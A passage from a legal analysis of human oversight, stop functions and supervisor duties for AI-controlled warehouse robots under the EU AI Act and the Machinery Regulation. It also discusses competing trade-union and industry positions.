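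The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the control room, this could mean cancelling a route, closing an aisle to robots or sending a worker to fetch the box instead. Reversal has limited use with physical machines because a robot can put a box back on the shelf but cannot undo an injury, so an override has to come before the movement. The overseer's rank matters as much as the interface, since someone who has to call a manager before pausing the fleet during the evening rush is not free to use the pause button.

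Under paragraph 4(e), the overseer must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unacceptable risk. The control room therefore needs a stop for each robot and another for the whole fleet, and both should work even when the fleet software has frozen. The display should also confirm that the robot has stopped, because an overseer who presses the button and sees no change cannot otherwise tell whether the robot has failed to stop or the display has failed to update.

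### Constraints that the system cannot override

The recital that explains Article 14 goes further than the article. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. High-risk systems should also help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

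If engineers penalise high speed when training a controller, it will usually drive slowly, but nothing guarantees this in situations the training did not cover. A speed limit in the motor drives, however, is a constraint in the recital's sense because the controller cannot change it. Similarly, a robot is hardly responsive to its operator if the controller can restart it after the overseer has stopped it.

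### Who staffs the control room

Effective oversight also depends on whom the deployer assigns to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. In a warehouse, support might mean a relief overseer for breaks and a technician on call. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

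Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers have no clear duty to implement them. In their view, the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the duty to monitor requires only passive observation. AESIA, by contrast, says the deployer must implement the provider's measures.

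AESIA's reading seems better. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", an odd phrase if the deployer could ignore those measures. But the duty depends on the provider's instructions. If they set no maximum number of robots per person, a deployer that assigns forty to one person has not broken any specific rule.

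There is a larger gap for machinery, because Article 26 does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products and the Machinery Regulation has no deployer duties. Unless the Commission closes this gap in the delegated acts, a logistics firm could buy a robot with an excellent oversight interface and have no duty under either law to assign a competent person to oversee it, though general workplace safety law would still apply. If the robots also score workers, Article 26 covers the scoring system from December 2027, but not the robots' driving.

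### Approving, driving, overseeing and reviewing

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement in which a person has some role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these arrangements by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce its output without their contribution, as when a computer acts only if someone approves. A person is on the loop if the system acts by default but they can prevent, change or override what it does, as when a computer gives someone a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A well-known scale of automation levels puts the approval and veto arrangements just one step apart, although the person's role is different in kind.

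For Baum and Laux, an overseer is always outside the default chain of decisions, and must also be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. One of their examples is an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when they judge it necessary. An overseer who watches attentively all day and never intervenes is still doing the job, because they would have prevented a bad output if there had been one.

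Baum and Laux's account fits Article 14 well, because people can only monitor, override or interrupt something that runs without them. However, Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms.

| Kind of involvement | Warehouse example | Can the person prevent a movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The arm waits for a click before every pick | Yes, by withholding approval |
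| Remote driving | A person steers the robot with a joystick | Yes, by not making it |
| Real-time oversight | A person watches the fleet and can stop any robot | Yes, if they notice in time |
| After-the-fact review | A safety manager reads the week's logs | Only later movements |
| Setting limits in advance | The deployer closes some aisles to robots during shift changes | Yes, if the limits cover it |

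AESIA usually recommends that a human approve each action in high-risk uses, and advises against relying on people on the loop. Its examples are an insulin pump whose doses a doctor validates and a system that proposes amounts of public aid. In both cases, the person has time to think. Approving each action suits a fleet of robots much less well. If each of the twelve robots makes 60 picks an hour and an overseer needs ten seconds to check each one, approving an hour's picks takes two hours, not counting steering movements. An overseer under that pressure would soon approve picks without checking them, and Baum and Laux do not count such a person as an overseer.

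The disagreement is partly about definitions. AESIA defines "on the loop" oversight as intervention after the action, which excludes interrupting an action in progress, the form of oversight robots most need.

A remote driver is in the loop because the robot does not move without them. Someone overseeing twelve robots can also become a driver, for example when they take the controls to steer a stuck robot out of an aisle. While they do this, they are part of the process they are meant to oversee, and nobody is watching the other eleven robots. Baum and Laux warn that combining the two roles can create conflicts of interest and automation bias. They suggest an independent overseer at another level of the organisation where a deployer cannot avoid combining the roles.

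Reviews after the fact are also useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many tasks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A weekly review might reveal that all twelve robots brake late on wet floors, which an overseer watching one robot at a time could easily miss. But a review cannot stop a moving robot, so it does not provide the ability described in paragraph 4(e).

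"Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, is a broader idea than human oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a philosophical version with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons changed. A self-driving car that responds to every pedestrian can still fail this condition if it doesn't track its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Tracing means that at least one person involved in the system's design or operation understands what it can do and can properly be held morally responsible for it.

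A warehouse robot might brake for everyone but always take the shortest route, which runs through a packing area that the managers want to keep quiet. It would fail the tracking condition even though its overseer could stop it at any time. Another robot might meet both conditions with nobody watching it, which would not satisfy Article 14.

### Does "effective" require a result?

Commentators disagree about what "effectively" requires in paragraph 1. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the penalties that courts will enforce when oversight fails, takes it to mean that a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. Gaube and colleagues, who offer a working definition of oversight but do not interpret the Act, judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In a commentary summarised by Leiden University (2026), Melanie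 Fink says effective oversight depends on the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. Fink cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer.

The wording suggests that Article 14 requires systems to make oversight possible. People "can" oversee them, overseers must be "enabled", and oversight must "aim" to reduce risk. A provider does not choose the deployer's staff, so it would be harsh to hold the provider in breach because one overseer fell asleep. But if any capability were enough, a working stop button would satisfy the law even in a control room where nobody could tell when to press it, and the word "effectively" would be redundant.

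A sensible middle position is that a trained person, working with the display and workload the provider planned for, should usually notice the dangers that oversight is meant to catch in time. Results are evidence of whether the design makes this possible. One missed hazard proves little, but if overseers in ten warehouses miss the same hazard, the design is probably at fault.

It is still unclear how effective overseers must be. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they spot mistakes that the system has not flagged. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either alone. Article 14 does not require synergy, but it seems to require the first two, because paragraph 4(a) refers to detecting anomalies.

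A breach of Article 14 will be hard to prove, however the article is interpreted. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many oversight decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address the requirement for effective oversight.

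The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" probably also excuses less than providers might claim. The maker of a cheap robot might argue that a detailed display would be disproportionate, or that paragraph 4(c) does not apply because nobody can interpret a learned controller's output. But the phrase qualifies the five abilities, not the duty of effective oversight in paragraph 1. The factors in paragraph 3 are risk, autonomy and context, not cost, although EU courts often consider burdens when they apply proportionality.

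The words "when technically feasible" are narrower still, because they apply only to built-in measures. A provider that cannot build in a measure can identify measures for the deployer to take, but the article contains no exemption if neither kind makes oversight effective. So the warehouse robot's provider can reasonably choose not to explain every steering command, but it must give the reason for a halt. AESIA treats the stop function as compulsory and calls for a mechanism for immediate deactivation whatever the level of autonomy. A robot holding a heavy box must still reach the safe state that paragraph 4(e) requires, even if this delays deactivation.

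### Four hard cases

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues have proposed for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to influence the system), epistemic access (an understanding of what it is doing), self-control, and fitting intentions (a willingness to do the job properly). These conditions help in cases where someone meets only some of them.

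A visitor who presses the red button on a warehouse robot has causal power. The visitor may also know more about the danger than anyone in the control room, having seen a child's foot under the rack. But the visitor has no training and doesn't know the robot's limits. In Baum and Laux's terms, the visitor is on the loop but is not an overseer. Article 14(4) also applies only to people who have been assigned oversight, so the provider cannot count the visitor towards meeting it. The button may still prevent an injury, and machinery law may require it. If the deployer trains a floor worker and authorises them to intervene, that worker can be an overseer with a better view than anyone in the control room.

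The opposite case is a remote overseer with full authority whose camera feed has frozen. This person can stop the robot but cannot monitor it or interpret what it does, and so lacks the abilities in paragraphs 4(a) and 4(c). Stopping the robot without a current picture is usually less dangerous than restarting it. If the robot has halted in front of a worker, the overseer may see an empty aisle in the old picture and tell it to carry on. A cautious design would disable remote restarts whenever the picture is out of date and require someone to check the area in person.

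A home user has no employer to assign an overseer and is not a deployer, so Article 26 does not apply. Paragraph 4 also fits badly, because it is written for systems supplied to a deployer who then assigns people to oversee them. But the provider's duty in paragraph 1 applies even without a deployer. For a robot toy with high-risk AI, the sensible conclusion is that the provider must build in nearly all the oversight measures and make them simple enough for a parent to use without reading the manual. A care company that brings its own robot into someone's home, however, is a deployer and can train its staff.

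Some movements are too fast for anyone to oversee in real time. An arm moving at one metre per second covers the last 20 centimetres to a worker's hand in a fifth of a second. Baum and Laux conclude that nobody meaningfully oversees a car's automatic emergency braking in real time. For critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept fully automatic action where people are physically too slow, as long as the system's design and safeguards assure its safety. Such automatic action is compatible with Article 14, which does not require oversight to address every risk by itself. But the provider must then control the risk by other means, and should not list the overseer as a safeguard against it. People can still influence such movements beforehand, for example by adjusting the distance at which the robot brakes.

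### Setting limits in advance

Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is hard to establish over AI agents, systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals. The provision assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. But agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reason. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

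This objection applies only partly to robots. A warehouse robot moves at walking pace through aisles that cameras can cover, and it can often stop in place. The point about kill switches concerns automatic triggers, whereas a person at a stop button can react to something nobody predicted. The difficulty of understanding behaviour still applies, because an overseer can see where a robot is going without knowing why, and the robot's maker may not know either. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to disclose enough for this kind of oversight. This would affect a robot maker that builds its controller on another company's model.

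Baum and colleagues agree that watching and intervening have limits, but reply that people can also exercise oversight before the system acts. The person in charge of the agent writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values, and conditions under which the agent must call for help. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round.

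In the warehouse, the logistics firm might close the aisles near the canteen to robots at lunchtime, forbid the arm to lift anything above shoulder height near a person, and require a robot to call the overseer after a minute without a clear route. If the firm then finds a cluster of sudden stops at one corner in the logs, it lowers the speed limit there.

Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design, which it can resemble, by asking whether the limits apply to a live process, fit a particular workplace, and can be revised in light of experience. The lunchtime closure counts as oversight on this test, unlike a top speed permanently fixed at the factory, which is design.

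Baum and colleagues match their proposal to Article 14(4). Being able to inspect what the agent did supports monitoring, and a clearly stated agenda supports interpretation. Being able to modify the agenda, together with tripwires and handovers to a person, supports overriding and stopping. They match nothing to paragraph 4(b), on automation bias, although someone who reads many uneventful logs may well come to trust later ones too easily.

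They also accept that an agenda and an inspection schedule can create an illusion of control, with paperwork that satisfies an auditor and changes nothing. Their account identifies four points at which the process can fail:

- The agenda may be incomplete, for example because nobody thought of the temporary staff who eat lunch in the loading bay.
- The software may translate a rule badly, so that "near a person" covers only people who are standing up.
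- The robot may fail to obey a rule that the software has translated correctly.
- Nobody may read the logs.

Baum and colleagues expect the deployer to set the agenda by default, within what the provider's design allows. This carries a legal risk, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, and it is unclear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification.

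The reply works only as an addition to live oversight, which is how Baum and colleagues present it. Paragraph 4(e) requires a means of intervening or stopping the system during operation, and Recital 73 calls for both built-in constraints and responsiveness to the operator. Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that if a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and cannot yet support it, its deployment should wait.

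Limits are easier to enforce on a warehouse robot than on most agents, because the most important ones concern speed, distance and location, which engineers can measure and restrict outside the learned controller. An instruction to give way to anyone who seems unsteady on their feet is much harder to enforce, because the robot must recognise unsteadiness using the same learned software that the instruction is meant to constrain.

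## The supervisor's role under the Machinery Regulation

The old Machinery Directive assumes that a mobile machine has a driver, who rides on it, walks beside it or steers it by remote control. It has no rules for driverless machines or for control rooms from which someone might monitor them. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation fills this gap by introducing the role of supervisor. The supervision requirements apply even if the machine contains no AI, so they cover a warehouse robot that runs on hand-written rules as well as one with a learned controller. They do not cover a robot arm bolted to the floor, because they belong to a chapter on the dangers of mobility.

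### What the supervisor sees and can do

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". The regulation defines this function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that delivers information or alerts and lets the supervisor give limited orders. The supervisor therefore does not have to watch every robot constantly. The regulation also sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise.

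The Regulation does not specify when supervision is relevant. The requirements in Annex III apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so this presumably depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. A company whose slow robots work in a locked enclosure might argue that nobody needs to supervise them remotely, but that argument is much weaker for robots that share aisles with people.

The information from the robot must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works. A single forward-facing camera would hardly be enough, because it would not show a worker kneeling behind the robot. The manufacturer could add rear cameras or connect the display to cameras on the ceiling. Delay also makes the view less accurate, because if the picture is two seconds old, a robot at full speed is three metres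 from where it appears to be.

The system must also alert the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations", present or impending, that require intervention. Engineers can program it to detect signs that something is wrong, for example when a robot has made no progress for a minute, two sensors disagree, or the arm is using more force than the weight of the box explains. But they cannot write an alarm for a situation they have not foreseen, so the requirement is impossible to meet if read strictly. Manufacturers will probably rely on the general rule that they must come as close to an objective as the state of the art permits.

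The supervisor can use this function only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They cannot use it to reroute the robot around a spill, raise its speed limit or tell its arm to put a box somewhere else. The robot's own safety functions keep working during a remote order, so an instruction to move to the end of the aisle should not drive it into someone standing in the way.

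A supervisor who steers a stuck robot with a joystick becomes a driver under the Regulation, because the term includes people who guide a machine by remote control. The driver must then be able to see well enough to operate the robot safely, and the robot must stop automatically in certain situations, such as when the driver loses control. Each remote control unit must also clearly identify the machine it controls, which is important when one desk serves twelve identical robots. A manufacturer can combine supervising and driving at the same desk but must meet the requirements for both.

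### When the picture or the link fails

The supervisory function may permit remote orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This condition is sensible for orders to start the machine. It legally requires blocking remote restarts when the camera picture is out of date, a precaution that Article 14 of the AI Act leaves to good design.

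The same condition is strange when applied to stopping. On a literal reading, a supervisor could not stop the robot remotely if the camera feed had frozen or if they had just learned that the laser scanner was broken, though these are among the situations in which they would most want to stop it. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, supports a different reading. It requires that nothing impede the automatic or manual stopping of moving parts, and that protective devices either remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a robot with a broken scanner should already have stopped.

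The visibility condition is better read as restricting starting and moving the robot, but not stopping it. A manufacturer can avoid the question by making the robot stop automatically whenever the supervisor loses visual contact.

The last and strictest rule in Section 3.2.4 is that the machine must be unable to operate unless the supervisory function is active. Article 14 does not require a system to stop working when its means of oversight are switched off.

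The Regulation does not define "active". Treating the supervisory function as active only while someone is on duty to respond seems more faithful to the text, because the function must alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention, and an alert that reaches nobody does not achieve this. "Active" could also mean only that the software is running and the radio link works, even with nobody in the control room. The definition of the function gives this reading some support, because it refers to surveillance by a device and does not require that surveillance to be permanent. A manufacturer could check that someone is on duty by having the supervisor confirm their presence every ten minutes, although the Regulation does not require such a check.

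If each of the twelve robots loses its radio link for two seconds at the same metal rack, a strict application of the Regulation would stop all of them there every time they pass. The Regulation specifies no tolerance for such gaps. Allowing one seems defensible, because the surveillance does not have to be permanent and the robot's own safety functions do not depend on the link. The tolerance has to be brief, though, since a robot at full speed travels 15 metres in ten seconds. A lost connection must also not create a hazard.

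### Limits on task, space and learning

Section 1.2.1 contains extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must record data on safety decisions and must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety.

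The limit on movement space is easier to enforce. A separate positioning system can stop the robot at the edge of its area without relying on the learned controller, and similar limits can restrict the arm's height and reach.

The task is harder to define. Suppose the controller learns that it can clear an aisle faster by pushing an abandoned trolley aside with the arm. The robot is in its aisle and, in a loose sense, still fetching boxes. But the manufacturer never assessed the risks of pushing trolleys, which might roll into someone.

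The Regulation does not state who defines the task. The manufacturer is the natural candidate, because its risk assessment must establish the machine's intended use, and its instructions must describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A company selling a humanoid robot could define the task as "general warehouse work" so that almost nothing falls outside it, but it would then have to assess the risks of everything that work includes.

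Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazard, even during a learning phase. The warehouse robot may learn a quicker route to the loading bay, but it may not learn from the absence of injuries so far that it can safely pass closer to people.

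The duty to make correction possible requires more than a stop button. If a person detector that learns on site has gradually begun to ignore people in reflective vests, stopping the robot prevents one accident, but the fault remains when it restarts. Correcting it might mean restoring the last tested version of the detector, retraining it or reducing the robot's top speed in the meantime. The supervisor's limited orders include none of these, so the manufacturer or a trained technician would have to do the work. The words "at all times" suggest that the manufacturer cannot leave correction until the next annual service. It would be prudent to keep an earlier, tested version of any component that learns.

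Whether these extra rules apply to a robot with a frozen controller depends on whether "self-evolving" includes frozen models, which is unsettled. The practical difference may be small, because errors in any control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the movement of all autonomous mobile machinery must take account of the risks in its area. For example, a robot with a frozen controller that could drive onto a loading ramp would still be unlawful if that was dangerous.

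### Fatigue and planned actions

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. They must take into account several principles, including "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Having a supervisor watch twelve robots' camera feeds for eight hours without alerts clearly goes against this principle. Automatic alerts help because the supervisor no longer has to search for problems. But another principle is to avoid a work rate set by the machine, and alerts can create one. If each of the twelve robots sends five alerts an hour, the supervisor receives one every minute on average.

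The supervisor may not strictly be an "operator" in this section, because the Regulation defines the driver as an operator but the supervisor only as a person. However, its definition of an operator includes anyone who operates or moves a machine, and someone who starts and stops robots from a desk does both. It would also be odd to protect the robot's cleaner from fatigue but not its supervisor.

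For self-evolving machines with varying autonomy, the manufacturer must adapt the interface to the operators' foreseeable characteristics. Where relevant, it must also make the machine respond appropriately to people, for instance through words or gestures, and explain its planned actions to operators clearly, such as "what it is going to do and why". A warehouse robot could project its path onto the floor and show a message that it is waiting for a person to leave the aisle.

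A learned controller's actions are difficult to explain, and software that generates a plausible explanation afterwards could mislead the supervisor. It is safer for the display to report only facts the manufacturer can check.

A worker who is just walking past is not an operator. The machine must respond appropriately to that worker, but section 1.1.6 does not require it to explain its planned actions to them. Section 1.3.7, on contact with moving parts and the stress of working near machines, protects passers-by more directly.

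### How the rules compare with Article 14

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the Machinery Regulation requires | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Instructions on remaining risks, any special training, travel areas and danger zones | Partial match; no rule that the supervisor must understand them |
| (a) Monitor the system and detect anomalies | A complete and accurate view, and automatic alerts | Stricter |
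| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing specific | Missing |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Communication of planned actions and the reasons for them | Stricter in content, but only for self-evolving machines and where relevant |
| (d) Decide not to use the system; disregard, override or reverse its output | Remote orders to stop, start or move to safety; correction of self-evolving machines | Narrower |
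| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A remote stop and a move to a safe state; no operation without an active supervisory function | Stricter, apart from the visibility condition |

The Machinery Regulation is more concrete than the AI Act on monitoring and stopping, and a manufacturer that meets section 3.2.4 properly will have done much of what Article 14 requires. The gap on automation bias is more serious than one empty row suggests, because good alerts can make that bias worse. A supervisor who has received an alert before every dangerous situation for six months may stop checking the screen between alerts, and then miss a dangerous situation that the software does not recognise.

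The Regulation's purpose is also narrower than Article 14's, because it does not extend to fundamental rights. If a supervisor notices a robot repeatedly pointing its cameras at the door of a prayer room, this is not a problem under section 3.2.4 as long as the robot moves safely.

### What the delegated acts must add

The requirements for high-risk AI that the Commission must add to Annex III by delegated act have to reflect the relevant parts of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect four other articles:

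- Article 17, on quality management systems
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs
- Article 72, on monitoring products after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The UK government expects relatively few machinery products to meet the high-risk threshold at present, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026). (EU rules on goods still largely apply in Northern Ireland.) The supervisor rules, however, cover autonomous mobile machinery whatever its risk class.

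The Commission has some freedom over the content. The European Union requires it to reflect "relevant" requirements and ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but it need not copy the Act's wording. The Commission could decide, for example, that section 3.2.4 already covers most of Article 14 and add only a rule on automation bias. This would be reasonable for stopping a robot, but less so for overriding it, where the Machinery Regulation gives the supervisor fewer options.

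A requirement to allow overriding could also conflict with section 3.2.4, which limits the supervisory function to a few orders. The Commission's new power to add requirements for high-risk AI does not clearly allow it to rewrite that section. If the delegated acts require a general ability to override the robot, manufacturers may have to provide it through the fleet software or a separate driving mode.

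Some of the AI Act's duties do not fit easily into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which sets requirements for the design and construction of machines. Human oversight fits well, because engineers can build a display or a stop function. Reporting an accident two years after sale fits poorly, because it is a task for the company rather than a feature of the machine.

Manufacturers could receive the final text of a delegated act shortly before it applies, because the amendment guarantees them no minimum period in between. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to an act and can extend this period by another two. An act that must apply by 2 August 2028 could therefore reach them as late as early June of that year, or early April if they use the extension.

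### Who must appoint a competent supervisor

The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers. The Commission probably could not add this duty, because the Machinery Regulation has no duties for deployers and a delegated act may amend only non-essential elements of a law. Imposing duties on every warehouse and hospital that uses a robot looks like an essential change, which would need new legislation.

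The delegated acts can affect the deployer indirectly, through the manufacturer's instructions. Manufacturers must already indicate there whether users need particular training, and the Commission could require them to specify the skills the supervisor needs and the maximum number of robots one person may supervise. But the Machinery Regulation would not oblige the logistics firm to follow those instructions.

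EU workplace safety law fills part of this gap. The 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work (89/391/EEC) requires employers to assess the risks to their workers, consider workers' capabilities when assigning tasks, and train them when introducing new equipment or technology. The work equipment directive (2009/104/EC) also requires employers to inform and train workers who use machines. A logistics firm that put an untrained temporary worker in charge of twelve robots would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

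In other respects, the two directives offer less protection than Article 26. Neither contains a specific duty to appoint a human overseer for an AI system or to give that person the authority to halt the fleet without asking a manager. Both also concern workers, so when a delivery robot moves through a hospital, patients and visitors depend on other laws. If the supervisor works for a robot supplier in another country, the hospital may have little say in who does the job, except through its contract.

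Member states could close much of the gap through their power to protect people when machines are in use. A national rule that only trained people may supervise mobile robots would seem to fall within that power. However, a manufacturer selling across the EU could then have customers under different staffing rules in each country, the kind of fragmentation that EU product law is meant to avoid.

### The trade unions' case

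Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the 2026 amendment leaves machinery without equivalent AI safeguards until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.

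The claim about timing is weak. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products did not yet apply when the amendment removed machinery from their direct scope. They were due to apply in August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them to August 2028 for all products, including surgical robots and toys. If machinery had stayed in Section A, its makers would have had the same two years without these duties. Workers have lost a year of protection because of this general delay.

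Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, and name data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management as subjects of the AI Act. They are right about data governance and bias, but the Regulation does address cybersecurity, requiring protection against corruption of safety software and against foreseeable malicious attacks. It also contains the rules on supervision, task limits and correction described above, and requires a notified body for self-evolving safety systems.

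The ETUC itself viewed the Regulation more favourably in an undated paper opposing a delay to some of its rules. It described Annex I as clear and the requirements for self-evolving machines as sufficient.

The unions have a stronger case about what happens after August 2028. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically then, but now they depend on delegated acts from the Commission. If the Commission is late, no high-risk AI requirements will apply to machinery in the meantime, because Article 2(2) of the AI Act excludes them whether or not the delegated acts exist. If the acts are weak, only an objection from the Parliament or the Council can stop them before they take effect.

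Ståhl and Romani are also right that standards cannot replace the law. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the Annex III requirements for high-risk AI. This does little before the delegated acts apply, because Annex III does not yet contain any requirements written specifically for high-risk AI, so it will provide less continuity during the transition than they expect.

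The forklift example shows a problem that the amendment did not cause. If the manufacturer built in the brake's AI and froze it after training, that AI may not be high-risk under the narrow reading of "self-evolving". The rule on recording safety decisions might not apply to it either. Even where the rule does apply, it is meant to let manufacturers demonstrate conformity to national authorities, and it gives drivers and safety representatives no right to see the data.

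### Industry's case

Industry groups complain of double regulation and late standards. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606300299*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, calls the move of machinery to Section B the minimum acceptable change. Its second-best option is a mechanism that would limit the AI Act wherever a product law has similar requirements. The legislators moved machinery to Section B and created such a mechanism for the products that stayed in Section A. Industry has received the amendment well, according to a summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

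The two laws do overlap. A robot maker subject to both would have had to demonstrate a safe stop, adequate instructions and protection against cyberattacks twice, to slightly different specifications. But "needless" is too strong, because the AI Act covers matters that machinery law leaves out, such as training data quality, and it already let manufacturers include its risk and quality management in their existing procedures. Most of the Act's content will also return through the delegated acts. Manufacturers will gain a single main legal framework, as EUROGIP points out, more than a shorter list of duties.

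The complaint about late standards is accurate, but moving machinery to Section B does not speed them up. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, reviewers had examined around 670 existing standards for use under the new Regulation. The Commission planned to restrict some of them where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. Participants were concerned about this partial coverage, particularly for AI and cybersecurity. Partial coverage can force makers of Part B products to use a notified body.

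Industry had asked for more than the amendment gave it. The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) sought to delay some of the Machinery Regulation's own rules. It asked for compulsory third-party assessment of self-evolving safety systems to start no earlier than 24 months after official guidance had defined the term, and for the cybersecurity rules to wait until December 2027. CECE (2025), which represents makers of construction equipment, lists the associations FEM, EGMF and CECIMO as co-signatories. The request cites late standards as the reason for delaying the cybersecurity rules, and uncertainty about which products are covered as the reason for delaying the AI rules.

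The ETUC replied that notified bodies can assess AI machines without harmonised standards by reviewing procedures against the state of the art, checking staff competence and working with test models. It also warned that a delay tied to unfinished guidance would have no fixed end. Both points are good, and later events have supported the second. But the ETUC is wrong to call the category of self-evolving systems clear, since manufacturers cannot tell from the text whether it includes frozen models. The 2026 amendment did not grant the delay, so outside assessment becomes compulsory on 20 January 2027 with the status of frozen models still unresolved.

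### The unfinished guide

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation that could settle some of these questions in practice. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group began work in January 2025, with subgroups on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines. Its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted slow progress on substantial modification, the concept that determines when a firm that changes a robot becomes its manufacturer.

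The Commission tentatively scheduled the next meeting of its Machinery Expert Group for 22 October 2026, but does not appear to have published minutes of a meeting on that date. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November, which cover cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibrations and overhead power lines. The cybersecurity chapter explains parts of section 1.2.1, but not its rules for self-evolving machines.

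In October, the editorial group had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions and was still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026, with no exact date.

There appears to be no public draft of the delegated acts either, although Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had launched a proposal. A manufacturer finishing a robot for sale in January 2027 therefore has to decide for itself when a supervisory function counts as active and whether a supervisor whose live picture has frozen may still press stop.

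## Emergency stops and safe states

Three EU provisions deal with what a robot does after a person or sensor triggers a stop, but none of them defines a safe state. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act set broad goals, which will apply to warehouse robots only through the delegated acts. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains more detailed rules.

### What the law requires of a stop

Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state. The wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets no time limit for the halt and no minimum duration for the safe state. It also refers to halting the AI system, which may not halt the machine. If the stop button froze only the warehouse robot's learned controller, the motors might keep following its last command. A useful stop has to act on the motors and brakes, whatever the controller is doing.

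Article 14(4)(e) covers only stops that a person triggers, while Article 15(4) covers faults that nobody may have noticed. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

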